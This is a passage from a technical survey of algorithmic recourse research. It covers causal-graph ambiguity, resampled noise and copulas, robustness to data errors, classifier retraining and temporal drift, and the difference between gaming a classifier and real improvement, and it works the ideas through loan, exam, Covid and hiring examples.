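Von Kügelgen and colleagues still assume that somebody knows which features cause which. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its example is a mortgage applicant for whom the data do not show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each causal graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt directly takes slightly more effort, but works under both graphs because the result no longer depends on which of the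 two affects the other.

Li and colleagues' stricter method fits a separate set of equations to every graph compatible with the data, again using Gaussian processes, and looks for the easiest action that works under all of them. Sometimes no such action exists. For example, the mortgage applicant might be able to change only their savings, while the lender looks only at debt. If one graph says that debt prevents saving, saving more leaves the debt unchanged under that graph, so the method finds no action that works under every graph. It finds none even if the other graph is correct and saving more would have got the applicant the mortgage.

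A looser version of the method accepts an action that works under a chosen share of the graphs. The researchers compared it with the strict version on simulated data with 20 features arranged in a chain, which 20 graphs fitted equally well. The strict version found advice for 341 of 1,000 rejected people, and the advice worked for 251 of them and failed for 90. When actions had to work under only 80% of the graphs, 436 people received advice, but it worked for only 184 and failed for 252. All 436 recommendations had passed a check against the fitted models, but the 80% rule lets an action fail under up to four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph can be one of those four.

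The looser rule did better in a simulated loan problem where applicants could not raise their savings directly. With eight candidate graphs, the strict method found advice for only 19 of 1,000 people. Accepting actions that worked in half of the graphs raised this to 202, and more people succeeded. So whether to relax the requirement depends on how restricted people's options are and how harmful it is to give someone advice that fails. Li and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the true graph is among the candidates.

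### The person who reapplies has changed

Even a bank that knew all the equations could mispredict the effect of its advice on the loan applicant. A counterfactual holds the noise terms fixed, but months or years may pass before the applicant reapplies. Their noise term includes thrift, which will probably stay the same, and a broken boiler, which is unlikely to happen every year.

Plečko and colleagues therefore divide each noise term into fixed noise, which stays with the person between the first decision and the second, and resampled noise, which takes a new random value. The advice depends heavily on this division. If the applicant's extra $2,500 reflects thrift, it is fixed, so a salary of $85,000 comes with a balance of $28,000 and the bank approves the loan. If it reflects a lucky year, it is resampled, so the expected balance is $25,500 and the bank's total is $12,500 too low.

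The idea has precedents. Karimi and colleagues noted in 2020 that averages for similar people may be more appropriate than individual counterfactuals when the noise includes circumstances that can change between loan applications. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses fixed and independently resampled noise as separate cases. Plečko and colleagues allow a single noise term to mix the two.

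They illustrate this with a student who fails an exam and can retake it two weeks later. The score is

T = X + 2·U1 − U2 + U3

and the pass mark is 1. X is 1 if the student attends office hours, where teaching assistants help with the material, and 0 otherwise. U1 is ability, U2 is stress and U3 is sleep, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The student did not attend office hours and scored 0, so their noise terms must add up to 0.

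If all the noise is fixed, attending office hours raises the score to exactly 1 and the student is certain to pass. But stress and sleep will probably be different in two weeks. The university can calculate the chance of passing as follows.

1. Before anyone sees the score, 2·U1 has a variance of 4, and the noise as a whole has a variance of 6.
2. The score of 0 is evidence about the student's ability. Given that score, 2·U1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 − 4²/6 = 4/3.
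3. The new values of stress and sleep add a variance of 2.
4. With office hours, the second score therefore has a mean of 1 and a variance of 10/3. Half of this distribution lies above the pass mark, so the chance of passing is 50%.

Without office hours, the mean is 0 and the variance is still 10/3, so a student who ignores the advice has a 29% chance of passing. The advice therefore raises the chance of passing from 29% to 50%, whereas the model with fixed noise predicted an increase from 0% to 100%.

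The forecast also depends on how much the university knows. Suppose the student's ability is U1 = 1, and they failed because they were stressed and slept badly. Someone who knew this would predict a second score with a mean of 1 + 2 = 3 and a variance of 2, which gives a 92% chance of passing. (Plečko and colleagues report 76%, but they use a mean of 2, which does not follow from their equation.) The university sees only the score, so its best estimate remains 50%.

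### What ordinary data can still reveal

These calculations assume that stress and sleep follow the same distributions at the retake as they did the first time. Plečko and colleagues call the general version of this assumption post-recourse stability. It has three parts:

- the noise terms of features that the action does not affect stay the same
- the fixed noise of the affected features stays the same
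- the resampled noise of the affected features has the same distribution as before, given the fixed noise

Retakes could easily violate the last condition. If average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1 before a second attempt, the student's chance of passing with office hours drops to 14%. People may also do better at a standardised test simply because they have taken it before.

Plečko and colleagues prove that if post-recourse stability holds, a feature's distribution after the action is the same as its existing distribution among people with the same values of its causes. The university can therefore use the scores of students who attended office hours the first time to predict the distribution of scores among students who attend before a retake. It still does not know where in that distribution a particular student will be.

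To describe this remaining uncertainty, Plečko and colleagues use quantiles. A person's quantile is the share of people with the same causes whose value is no higher than theirs. The student who scored 0 without office hours is at the 50% quantile. A copula is a function that describes how two quantiles, here those before and after the action, vary together. Plečko and colleagues use one called Frank's copula:

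C(u, v) = −(1/θ) · ln[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)]

C(u, v) is the probability that the old quantile is at most u and the new one is at most v. The strength of the connection depends on θ and is expressed as Kendall's τ, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. At τ = 1, everyone keeps their quantile. At τ = 0, the old quantile gives no information about the new one, and at τ = −1 the order is reversed.

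In the budgeting course example, a person who scores 0.5 without the course is at the 69% quantile. If they take it, they stay at that quantile in Model A and score 1.5, so τ is 1. In Model B they move to the 31% quantile and still score 0.5, so τ is −1. Of Karimi and colleagues' two methods, individual counterfactuals with additive noise correspond to τ = 1, and averages for similar people correspond to τ = 0. In the exam example τ is about 0.46, although the copula there has a slightly different shape from Frank's.

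To predict the result of an action, a program first estimates from ordinary data how each feature's distribution depends on its causes. It then finds the person's current quantile for each feature that the action affects, draws new quantiles from the copula and converts them back into values, working through the graph from causes to effects. Running the classifier on many such draws gives a probability of success. The analyst cannot determine τ from ordinary data, so has to try several values and see how much the probability changes.

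Plečko and colleagues did this with the records of 10,459 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. They chose rejected applicants with missed payments on more than 30% of their accounts and revolving debt above 50% of their credit limit. The simulated action reduced these figures to 15% and 20% respectively. As τ fell from 1 to 0.7, the range of predicted scores widened, so the probability of approval depended on τ. The correct value of τ is unknown because the records do not show what happened to anyone who took the action.

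### Learning from people who have acted

A lender could estimate τ if it had recourse data, Plečko and colleagues' term for observations of the same people before and after they act. Such data cover only people the classifier initially rejected, since nobody else needs recourse.

This selection can make office hours look more effective than they are. In the exam example, students who fail without attending office hours score −1.37 on average. If they all retook the exam, again without office hours, they would average −0.91, because some of them had been unusually stressed or tired the first time. If they attended office hours instead, their average would rise by 1.46 from the first exam. An analyst who attributed the whole rise to office hours would overestimate the true effect of 1 by almost half.

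Plečko and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating how the second quantile depends on the first, without assuming that the first quantiles are spread evenly. They also provide a statistical test of whether Frank's copula and post-recourse stability fit the data. If the test rejects these assumptions and there are enough recourse data, a third procedure predicts each feature's new value directly from its old value and the old and new values of its causes.

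Including the old values helps because they contain information about the fixed noise. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Plečko and colleagues prove that, with enough data, including them reduces the average squared prediction error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and ρ is the correlation between the noise before and after the action. In the exam example, ρ is 2/3, so the error falls from 6 to 10/3.

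They tested these procedures on simulated applicants modelled on the home credit records. In one version, Frank's copula was correct, with τ = 2/3. In the other, every applicant's quantile rose after they acted, which violates post-recourse stability. They ran the test 100 times on each version, using 5,000 ordinary records and 500 pairs of observations from before and after an action. The test raised false alarms at about the expected rate when the copula was correct, and usually detected the problem when it was wrong.

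They then compared three ways of predicting results for 50 new people in the version without stability. The procedure that used old values came closest to the true distribution of scores, followed by ignoring the old values and then by relying on Frank's copula. An analyst who makes the wrong stability assumption can therefore do worse than one who ignores a person's history.

All the before-and-after observations in these tests came from simulations. A real lender could collect some by linking repeat applications from the same people, but it would also need to know what each applicant had done in between. The procedures also assume that whether a person follows the advice depends only on features the lender has recorded. Motivation could easily violate this assumption, since a determined applicant may be more likely both to follow the advice and to succeed.

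## Will the advice still work if the data contain errors or conditions change?

Even if the bank knows the savings equation exactly, its advice to aim for a salary of $85,000 can fail. A figure in the applicant's file may be wrong, the bank may replace its classifier before the applicant reapplies, or living costs may rise while the applicant looks for a better-paid job. A safety margin helps in each case, but the right size depends on what might go wrong.

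### Errors in the person's data

With an income of $85,000, the applicant should have $28,000 in the bank, which brings the bank's total to exactly the $225,000 required. If the balance is $100 lower than expected, the total is $500 too low and the bank refuses the loan again.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, proved that the cheapest advice is nearly always this fragile. They start with the people whom the bank could plausibly be dealing with, given what is in the file:

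B(x) = {CF(x, Δ) : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε}

Here Δ is a list of deviations, one for each feature, ‖Δ‖ is their overall size, and ε is the largest size the bank wants to guard against. CF(x, Δ) is the counterfactual version of person x after those deviations, including their effects on other features in the causal model. If the applicant's salary drops by $1,000, their balance also drops by $300. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call B(x) a counterfactual neighbourhood. It represents a real change in circumstances better than a typing error, because a typing error in one figure would not change the others.

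Robust recourse has to work for everyone in the neighbourhood:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(CF(x′, A)) = 1 for every x′ in B(x), and A feasible

where 1 means approval. An action here is an amount of change ("get a $10,000 raise"), so an error in the starting salary carries over to the final one.

The ordinary advice that takes the least effort fails for somebody in B(x), however small ε is. This theorem has three conditions. Larger changes must take more effort (formally, cost is strictly convex in the size of the change and lowest at no change). Anyone who can make a change must also be able to make a smaller one of the same kind. The causal model must have additive noise.

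To prove this, suppose the $10,000 raise also worked for somebody who earned $10 less than the applicant. That person would then earn $84,990 and have a balance of $27,997. But the applicant could reach the same profile with a raise of $9,990, so the $10,000 raise would not be the option requiring the least effort. The proof needs the second condition because someone whose only option is to finish a degree may overshoot the decision boundary and get a margin by accident.

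### How large a margin?

For a linear classifier and linear causal equations, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that robust advice is just ordinary advice for a stricter classifier. The bank's software replaces the threshold b with

b + ε·‖Jᵀw‖*

where w contains the classifier's weights and J describes how a deviation in each feature affects all the features after the action. The last factor, a dual norm, is the largest drop in the score that deviations of overall size 1 can cause.

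A dollar missing from the applicant's balance lowers the bank's total by 5, while a dollar missing from their salary lowers it by only 2.5, including the effect on savings. If the deviations can add up to at most $1,000, the worst case is a balance that is $1,000 short, which raises the threshold by 5,000 to 230,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5, so the applicant needs $2,000 more salary to allow for this and should aim for $87,000. If both figures could be $1,000 too high at once, the applicant would need $3,000 more.

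The margin of 5,000 is a fifth of the applicant's original gap of 25,000, so the applicant has to do 20% more. Someone who had missed the threshold by only 5,000 would have to do twice as much as without the margin. A fixed margin therefore increases the required effort by the largest percentage for people who only just missed the threshold.

When the classifier is a neural network, there is no such formula. The method for differentiable classifiers alternates between searching for the person in the neighbourhood for whom the current advice works worst and adjusting the advice to help that person. The search can miss the worst case, so the method doesn't guarantee that the advice will work for everyone in the neighbourhood.

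Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their methods on five datasets: two on reoffending, one on German credit, one on US demographics and one of partly simulated loan applicants. They first searched for the smallest deviation that would make the advice that asked for the least change fail. It was typically between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation. Loan amounts in the German data have a standard deviation of 2,822 Deutsche Marks, so this range runs from about 28 marks to less than a pfennig.

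They then produced advice meant to withstand deviations of 0.001 to 0.5 standard deviations. With linear classifiers, the search found no deviation within the chosen limit that made the advice fail, but deviations just beyond the limit did, so the advice was no more demanding than necessary. With neural networks, the method worked well up to 0.01, but some of the advice failed at 0.1 and 0.5.

Sometimes no robust advice exists, even if everybody has ordinary recourse. Imagine a classifier that approves people in narrow stripes of the feature space. Everyone has a stripe nearby, but if the stripes are narrower than the possible error, nobody can be sure of landing in one. The lender can make this less likely by adding a penalty when it trains the classifier:

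μ1 · max |h(x + δ) − h(x) − δ·∇h(x)| + μ2 · ‖∇h(x) for features people cannot change‖

In this formula, h is the classifier's score, ∇h(x) is its slope at x, and the maximum is over small deviations δ. The first term discourages the score from curving sharply near real people's data, and the second discourages reliance on features such as age. The constants μ1 and μ2 set the strength of each term.

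With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations, this penalty increased the share of people who could get robust advice by up to 100%. Accuracy did not fall on three of the datasets and fell by at most 3% on the others. Training on changeable features alone also helped, but often led to poor predictions.

### When the bank replaces its classifier

Banks retrain their classifiers as new data arrive. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method for giving advice that survives this, which they named ROAR. It treats the choice of advice as a contest against the worst plausible new classifier:

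minimise over x′ the maximum over δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x′), 1) + λ·cost(x, x′)

Here w contains the current weights, δ is a change to them within some limit, ℓ is a penalty for falling short of approval, and λ sets how heavily effort counts. ROAR alternates between finding the change in weights that most increases the penalty for the current recommendation and adjusting the recommendation to withstand that change.

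The researchers used three pairs of datasets with real changes between them. The first pair was German credit records before and after other researchers corrected coding errors, the second was earlier and later loans to small businesses in California, and the third was records of pupils at two Portuguese schools. They generated advice with a classifier trained on the first dataset in each pair, then checked it against a classifier trained on the second. The table shows the results for logistic regression, with effort measured as the sum of the changes in all features.

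| Data | Method | Average effort | Worked with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Wachter and colleagues | 1.02 | 54% |
| German credit | Ustun and colleagues | 0.85 | 53% |
| German credit | ROAR | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small business loans | Wachter and colleagues | 3.57 | 31% |
| Small business loans | Ustun and colleagues | 1.50 | 16% |
| Small business loans | ROAR | 3.14 | 98% |
| School pupils | Wachter and colleagues | 8.37 | 29% |
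| School pupils | Ustun and colleagues | 5.29 | 43% |
| School pupils | ROAR | 10.88 | 67% |

Upadhyay and colleagues also tried Karimi and colleagues' causal method on the German data, where it worked 93% of the time. They suggest this is because the method accounts for causal links. But it also demanded more effort than ROAR (4.73), and larger changes would tend to last longer anyway.

ROAR can return advice that is more demanding than necessary, because its optimisation problem can have several local minima. It was therefore unclear how much of the extra effort was needed for robustness. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) presents the first algorithm that provably finds the best solution for logistic regression and similar models. It allows every weight to change by up to α. The worst new classifier then depends only on the sign of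 each feature, so the algorithm can improve the advice one feature at a time and recalculate the worst case whenever a feature reaches zero.

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, limit the combined change in all the weights instead. The bank's rule gives salary a weight of 1 and the balance a weight of 5. If each weight can fall by 0.1, the applicant needs a raise of about $14,800 to be safe. If the two changes can add up to only 0.1, the worst case is that the salary loses all of it, because the salary is the larger number, and a raise of about $13,500 is enough. (These figures include the savings that come with a raise. Both papers measure effort as if features were independent.)

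In general, Kyaw and colleagues' algorithm tries changing one weight at a time, solves a simpler problem for each and keeps the best answer. They state their optimality theorem for a family of limits on how much the weights can change, but the argument they sketch works only when the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, as it does in their experiments. Under other limits in the family, spreading the change over several weights can do more damage than changing just one.

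With this limit and logistic regression, ROAR's solutions scored 21% to 100% worse than the optimal ones on German credit and 63% to 2,500% worse on small business loans. The score combines effort with the penalty for falling short under the worst new classifier. Much of the apparent worsening of the score from requiring robustness therefore came from the search method. Allowing every weight to change by the full α made the optimal score 14% to 210% worse, as one would expect from a stronger guarantee.

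Real changes can exceed either limit. When Kyaw and colleagues tested advice against a classifier trained on the later business loans, their own method did best at high success rates, but a version of ROAR offered a better trade-off at lower ones. They suspect that the classifier had changed by much more than α.

A bank may also have some idea of what its next classifier will look like, for instance because it plans to tighten its lending policy. Kayastha and colleagues use such a forecast without relying on it completely. They minimise

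β·R + (1 − β)·C

where R is how much worse the advice does in the worst case than the most robust advice, and C is how much worse it does than advice tailored to the forecast if the forecast is right. In their experiments, giving up a little worst-case protection often brought a large improvement when the forecast was right. Trusting it completely (β = 0) was costly when it was wrong. They do not explain how to produce a good forecast, and their proof of optimality covers only β = 0 and β = 1.

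Even without new data, a bank that retrains its classifier may get a different one, because many models can fit the same records almost equally well. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for advice that works under all of them. They approximate the set of near-best models by an ellipsoid, which gives a simple formula for the lowest score that any of them assigns to a profile x:

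w·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

Here ε is how much worse a model may fit than the best model, and H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The margin is largest for profiles whose scores are most uncertain given the training data.

One experiment on a diabetes dataset compared advice from two methods, ElliCE and ROAR. The advice counted as a success only if every neural network in a set of slightly altered versions gave the favourable result. ElliCE succeeded for 98% of people and ROAR for 31%, although ElliCE's recommendations were 73% further from the person's starting point than ROAR's. This kind of safety margin is designed for models that fit the old data well, so it may be too small if the new data are different.

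All these methods assume that the classifier changes for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, people following the advice can cause the change. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026), their efforts raise or lower the acceptance threshold while the scoring model stays fixed.

### When conditions change while the person acts

A fixed margin works less well against a trend. Suppose rising living costs take $50 a month from the applicant's balance, which uses up the $1,000 margin in 20 months. If the applicant needs two years to reach $87,000, their balance is $1,200 lower than planned. The bank's total is then $224,000, and the bank refuses the loan. A bank that had forecast the rising costs could have recommended $87,400 instead.

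De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, proved that no fixed margin is enough for every combination of trend and delay. They model each feature at time t as a function of its causes, some of them in the past, plus a new noise term. The function can change over time, for example because of inflation.

De Toni and colleagues proved that a bank can calculate exactly what an action will do for one person at a future date only if the noise has no variance, because next year's noise has not happened yet and the bank cannot infer it from today's file. Advice based on averages for similar people does better. If the averages and the pattern of variation stay constant over time, the best advice today remains the best however long the person takes to follow it. If there is a trend, the required change depends on when they finish.

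De Toni and colleagues reject the obvious response of giving people new advice when they come back, because acting on that advice takes time too. The delay is a serious problem if the advice is to get a degree. It seems less serious for the loan applicant, who after two years is only $1,000 short on the bank's total and could make that up with $200 of savings.

The paper's own method forecasts how the person's features will have changed by a chosen date. It samples possible futures and looks for an action that works even in the worst of them. The recommended action therefore includes a larger margin where the forecast is unfavourable or uncertain.

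They tested their method on three datasets, including two real-world ones that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had also used. Since no public dataset follows the same people between applications, they added trends and seasonal cycles to the data. They estimated the causal equations from the first 50 time steps and checked whether the advice worked at later dates. On the loan data, their method still worked for 72% of people at step 100, compared with 39% for the best alternative, although its success varied widely between runs. It did about as well as the best alternative on the demographic data (96% against 97%) and worse on the reoffending data (78% against 87%).

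The poor result on the reoffending data came from a forecast that underestimated the trend. With a perfect forecast, the method beat all the others. The experiments therefore support planning for trends that a lender can predict, but give little evidence about how well a lender could predict real trends. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) approaches the same problem by learning which advice lasts.

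### Who should pay for the margin?

Robust advice requires more effort from people whom the bank has already refused. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on how often ordinary advice fails. Dividing average effort by the success rate gives the effort per success. In Upadhyay and colleagues' results for small business loans, this is 3.2 for robust advice from ROAR and 9.4 for ordinary advice from Ustun and colleagues' method, so robust advice avoids a lot of wasted effort. ROAR requires more effort per success on the other two datasets, with 3.3 against 1.6 for German credit and 16.2 against 12.3 for the school pupils, so the objection that robust advice demands too much has some force there.

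But this measure includes only effort. An applicant who spends two years getting a raise and is then turned down has also gone two years without the loan, and may have little reason to trust later advice. Better algorithms should also reduce the effort that robustness requires.

The bank could instead bear the risk by promising a loan to anyone who follows its advice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue against this with the example of someone who saves the recommended amount but meanwhile has their working hours cut. If that person is now likely to default, lending to them may hurt both them and the bank.

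This is convincing when the person's circumstances have become worse, but much less so when the bank has swapped one classifier for another that is equally accurate, since the swap does not make the applicant any less likely to repay. The bank could keep using the old classifier for people who are already following its advice. A balance that is $100 short hardly changes the risk either, so the bank could overlook it at little cost.

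The bank could let applicants choose their own margin against the remaining risk. It could tell this applicant that a $10,000 raise is enough if nothing changes, that $12,000 also covers a $1,000 shortfall in savings, and that $12,400 covers two years of rising living costs. De Toni and colleagues note that some people may prefer easier advice that gradually becomes less reliable, and someone who expects a raise next month has little reason to seek a larger one to cover two years of rising costs.

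## Does the advice improve a person's real prospects or only the score?

A safety margin helps the applicant get the loan, but the bank also cares whether they will repay it. Suppose the applicant leaves $5,000 of bills unpaid, so that their balance is $30,000 on the day the bank checks it. The bank's total reaches $225,000 and the bank lends, although the applicant is no better able to repay than before. This is gaming, a change that raises the predicted score but not the outcome it predicts. If the applicant had saved the $5,000 by spending less, they would have had more money to fall back on. This would have been improvement, a change in the outcome that the decision-maker tries to predict.

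The recourse methods described so far do not distinguish between these two routes, because they only require the classifier's decision to change.

### Causes and symptoms

Training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the outcome, whether or not it causes the outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a car insurer. If defensive drivers tend to buy minivans, owning one predicts a lower risk, but buying one does not make a reckless driver more careful.

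A feature can also be a symptom, meaning an effect of the outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, work through a case with one cause and one symptom. A hospital wants to admit only visitors who are free of Covid. Half of all visitors are vaccinated. In this deliberately simple model, 91% of vaccinated visitors and 9% of unvaccinated ones are free of Covid, and the presence or absence of symptoms matches the truth 95% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

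| Visitor | Chance of being free of Covid | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 99% | Admit |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 65% | Admit |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 35% | Refuse |
| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 0.5% | Refuse |

With a threshold of 50%, the hospital admits everyone without symptoms and nobody else. Getting vaccinated has a cost of 0.5 and suppressing symptoms with cough drops has a cost of 0.1, so the lowest-cost recourse for every refused visitor is to take cough drops. All of them then get in, but still only 5% are free of Covid. The classifier is right about only 5% of those who follow the advice, compared with 95% of visitors in general.

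Karimi and colleagues' causal method also recommends cough drops, because it models how features affect each other but does not include the outcome.

### Making the classifier harder to game

If the hospital ignored symptoms and admitted everyone who is vaccinated, nobody could get in by taking cough drops, but the classifier's accuracy would fall from 95% to 91%.

Research on strategic classification looks for better ways to protect a classifier from people who respond to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier f, and a Contestant, who can change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and refusal −1, so they make the change if it gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to maximise

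P(h(x) = f(Δ(x)))

where h(x) is the correct decision for the original features and Δ(x) is the profile the Contestant presents.

Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a family's home to predict how well a child will do. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 99 books to get a place. The school can then require 199. Only families who started with 100 or more can reach that number, so the school's decisions are as accurate as if nobody had bought books to get in. But every qualifying family that started with fewer than 199 has to buy books that may go unread.

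Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms for costs with a simple structure like this one, and proved that for general costs even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. Finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve can also be hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

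The Jury's goal depends on the original features, so any change people make counts as gaming. This makes sense for spam, which Hardt and colleagues used in their experiments, because a spammer who rewords a message is still sending spam. It makes less sense for parents who buy 100 books and read them to their children. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt define improvement as a change to a causal feature that changes both the classification and the true outcome. They argue that classifiers designed without distinguishing improvement from gaming can be too conservative and burden society, and that anyone who succeeds in encouraging improvement must be doing some form of causal modelling.

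### Advice that has to improve the outcome

König and colleagues leave the classifier's use of symptoms alone and change the advice instead. Their method, improvement-focused causal recourse, solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y′ = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ

where Y′ is the true outcome after action a, 1 is the favourable value and γ is the required chance of success. Changing a symptom has no effect on Y′, so the method recommends only actions on causes.

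The individual version needs the full structural causal model, including the equation for the outcome. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms almost certainly has Covid. According to the equations, anyone unvaccinated and infected would have been free of Covid if vaccinated. The chance that vaccination would have worked for this visitor is therefore 99.5%.

The subpopulation version uses the average for similar people, as Karimi and colleagues' second method does. Here there are no features to match people on, so everyone gets the same estimate, 91%.

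Neither version has anything useful to offer the 13% of refused visitors who are already vaccinated, because the example contains no other cause.

A person who improves also needs the classifier to recognise it. Suppose that after the action the classifier's scores average γ, and let η be the chance that the score exceeds the threshold t. Scores above the threshold are at most 1 and the others are at most t, so

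γ ≤ η + (1 − η)·t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%.

For the subpopulation version, the optimal ordinary classifier satisfies the condition on average scores if there are no hidden confounders and the new profiles resemble some in the training data. The individual version requires a special predictor that also uses the action the person took and their old features, which contain evidence about the noise terms.

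König and colleagues tested their method on simulated people in four datasets. In the first, all features were causes of the outcome, while the second included a feature that was a symptom. The third simulated programmers, whose skill depends on experience and education and affects their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The fourth used a more detailed Covid model. The table compares the individual version of the method with causal recourse that aims only for acceptance, both with a target probability of 95%.

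| Data | Advice aims for | Improved | Accepted | Accepted by similar models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | Acceptance | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| All causes | Improvement | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One symptom | Acceptance | 23% | 100% | 73% | 2.18 |
| One symptom | Improvement | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programmers | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers | Improvement | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
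| Covid | Acceptance | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid | Improvement | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

Even when gaming was impossible, about half of the people who followed acceptance-focused advice did not improve, because the advice only takes people to a score of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of the favourable outcome.

Improving took the programmers about 100 times as much effort as gaming the classifier, but this ratio depends on effort values that the researchers chose. They set the effort of adding a GitHub contribution at 0.0001 and the effort of moving up one level of education at 5. The experiments also assumed that the causal model was correct, which favours a method that relies heavily on it.

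### Retraining on people who followed the advice

The "similar models" in the table were trained on data from before anyone followed the advice. If many people follow it, the next classifier's training data will include them too. Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the data in this way.

In the simple Covid example, the original classifier adds 3.7 points for being vaccinated and 5.1 for having no symptoms, subtracts 4.3, and admits anyone whose total is above zero. An unvaccinated visitor who suppresses their symptoms with cough drops scores 0.8 and gets in. König and colleagues then retrained the classifier on equal numbers of records from before and after people took the advice. The new classifier adds 4.1 points for being vaccinated and 3.3 for having no symptoms, and subtracts 4.8, so it admits only people who are both vaccinated and free of symptoms. The same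 visitor now scores −1.5 and is refused, as are 87% of all those who took the cough drops.

König's later paper, *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, examines when advice still works after this kind of retraining. It calls advice performatively valid if the best retrained classifier still accepts everyone the original would have accepted after they followed the advice. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

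Advice is valid if, once the bank knows someone's new features, learning that they followed advice would not help it predict the outcome. A hospital's advice to take cough drops fails this test, because learning that a visitor without symptoms followed it helps a great deal in predicting whether they are ill. The paper proves that, without hidden confounders, advice can become invalid only by changing a symptom or depending on one.

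The danger of depending on a symptom is less obvious. Suppose half of all job applicants have a degree, and applicants' autonomy is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it exceeds 0.55. Applicants without a degree are active on GitHub only if they are qualified, while those with a degree are always active. The employer accepts everyone with a degree, because 55% of them are qualified, and refuses applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

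Everyone in the refused group has autonomy below 0.55. If they all get degrees, only the 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Once the group makes up a fifth of the data on applicants with degrees, the qualified share of that data falls to about 48%, and the retrained classifier refuses everyone with a degree. A degree is a real cause of skill, but the advice went only to people whose lack of GitHub activity showed that a degree would probably not be enough. The individual version of improvement-focused recourse would have calculated the 18% and, with a target of 50%, would not have recommended a degree.

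The paper proves that advice to change only causes remains valid under either of two conditions:

- The unobserved influences on the outcome and its symptoms take new, independent values before the person reapplies.
- These influences stay the same, and the features reveal the same combination of them before and after the action.

Linear equations with additive noise meet the second condition. Suppose Y = C + U and S = Y + V, where C is the cause, S is the symptom, and U and V are noise. Then S − C = U + V. Raising C raises S by the same amount, so S − C stays the same and the bank learns the same thing about the noise as before.

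The experiments used five kinds of simulated equations and a model fitted to real college admissions data. The researchers made symptoms easier to change than causes, then retrained each classifier on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed advice. For people who followed acceptance-focused advice, the acceptance rate fell by about 80 percentage points on the college data, by 85 to 98 points in four of the simulations, and by at most 16 in the fifth. For those who followed improvement-focused advice, it did not fall in any of them, including those where the proofs do not apply. These effects are large, but every refused person in the simulations acted on the advice, and real lenders would probably see a much smaller response.

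### Does repeated retraining settle down?

When a bank retrains its model, its advice will change, and people who follow the new advice will change the data again. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. The simplest way to look for a stable model is repeated risk minimisation, which means deploying a model, collecting the new data, fitting the best model to them and repeating. This converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions is missing, it can fail to converge. Strategic classification is a special case, but as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, the general framework needs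 only an assumption about how smoothly the data change and does not have to specify what people want.

Avasarala and colleagues apply this framework to recourse. Their recommended action, which balances score against effort, has a compact form for all features together. If w contains the weights of the linear score, G_x the total effects of the features on each other and C the costs, and κ again sets how much the score counts relative to effort, the action is

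a* = (κ/2)·C⁻¹·G_x·w

The action changes the features by G_xᵀa* and the true outcome by G_yᵀa*, where G_y contains the features' effects on the outcome. A feature that is purely a symptom has an effect of zero.

A case with one symptom shows how retraining can go wrong. Let the feature and the outcome both average zero, let the feature have a variance of 1, and suppose the best weight before anyone acts is 1. If the action costs 1 per squared unit, everyone raises the feature by κw/2 and the outcome stays the same. Least squares then gives

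new w = 1 / (1 + (κw/2)²)

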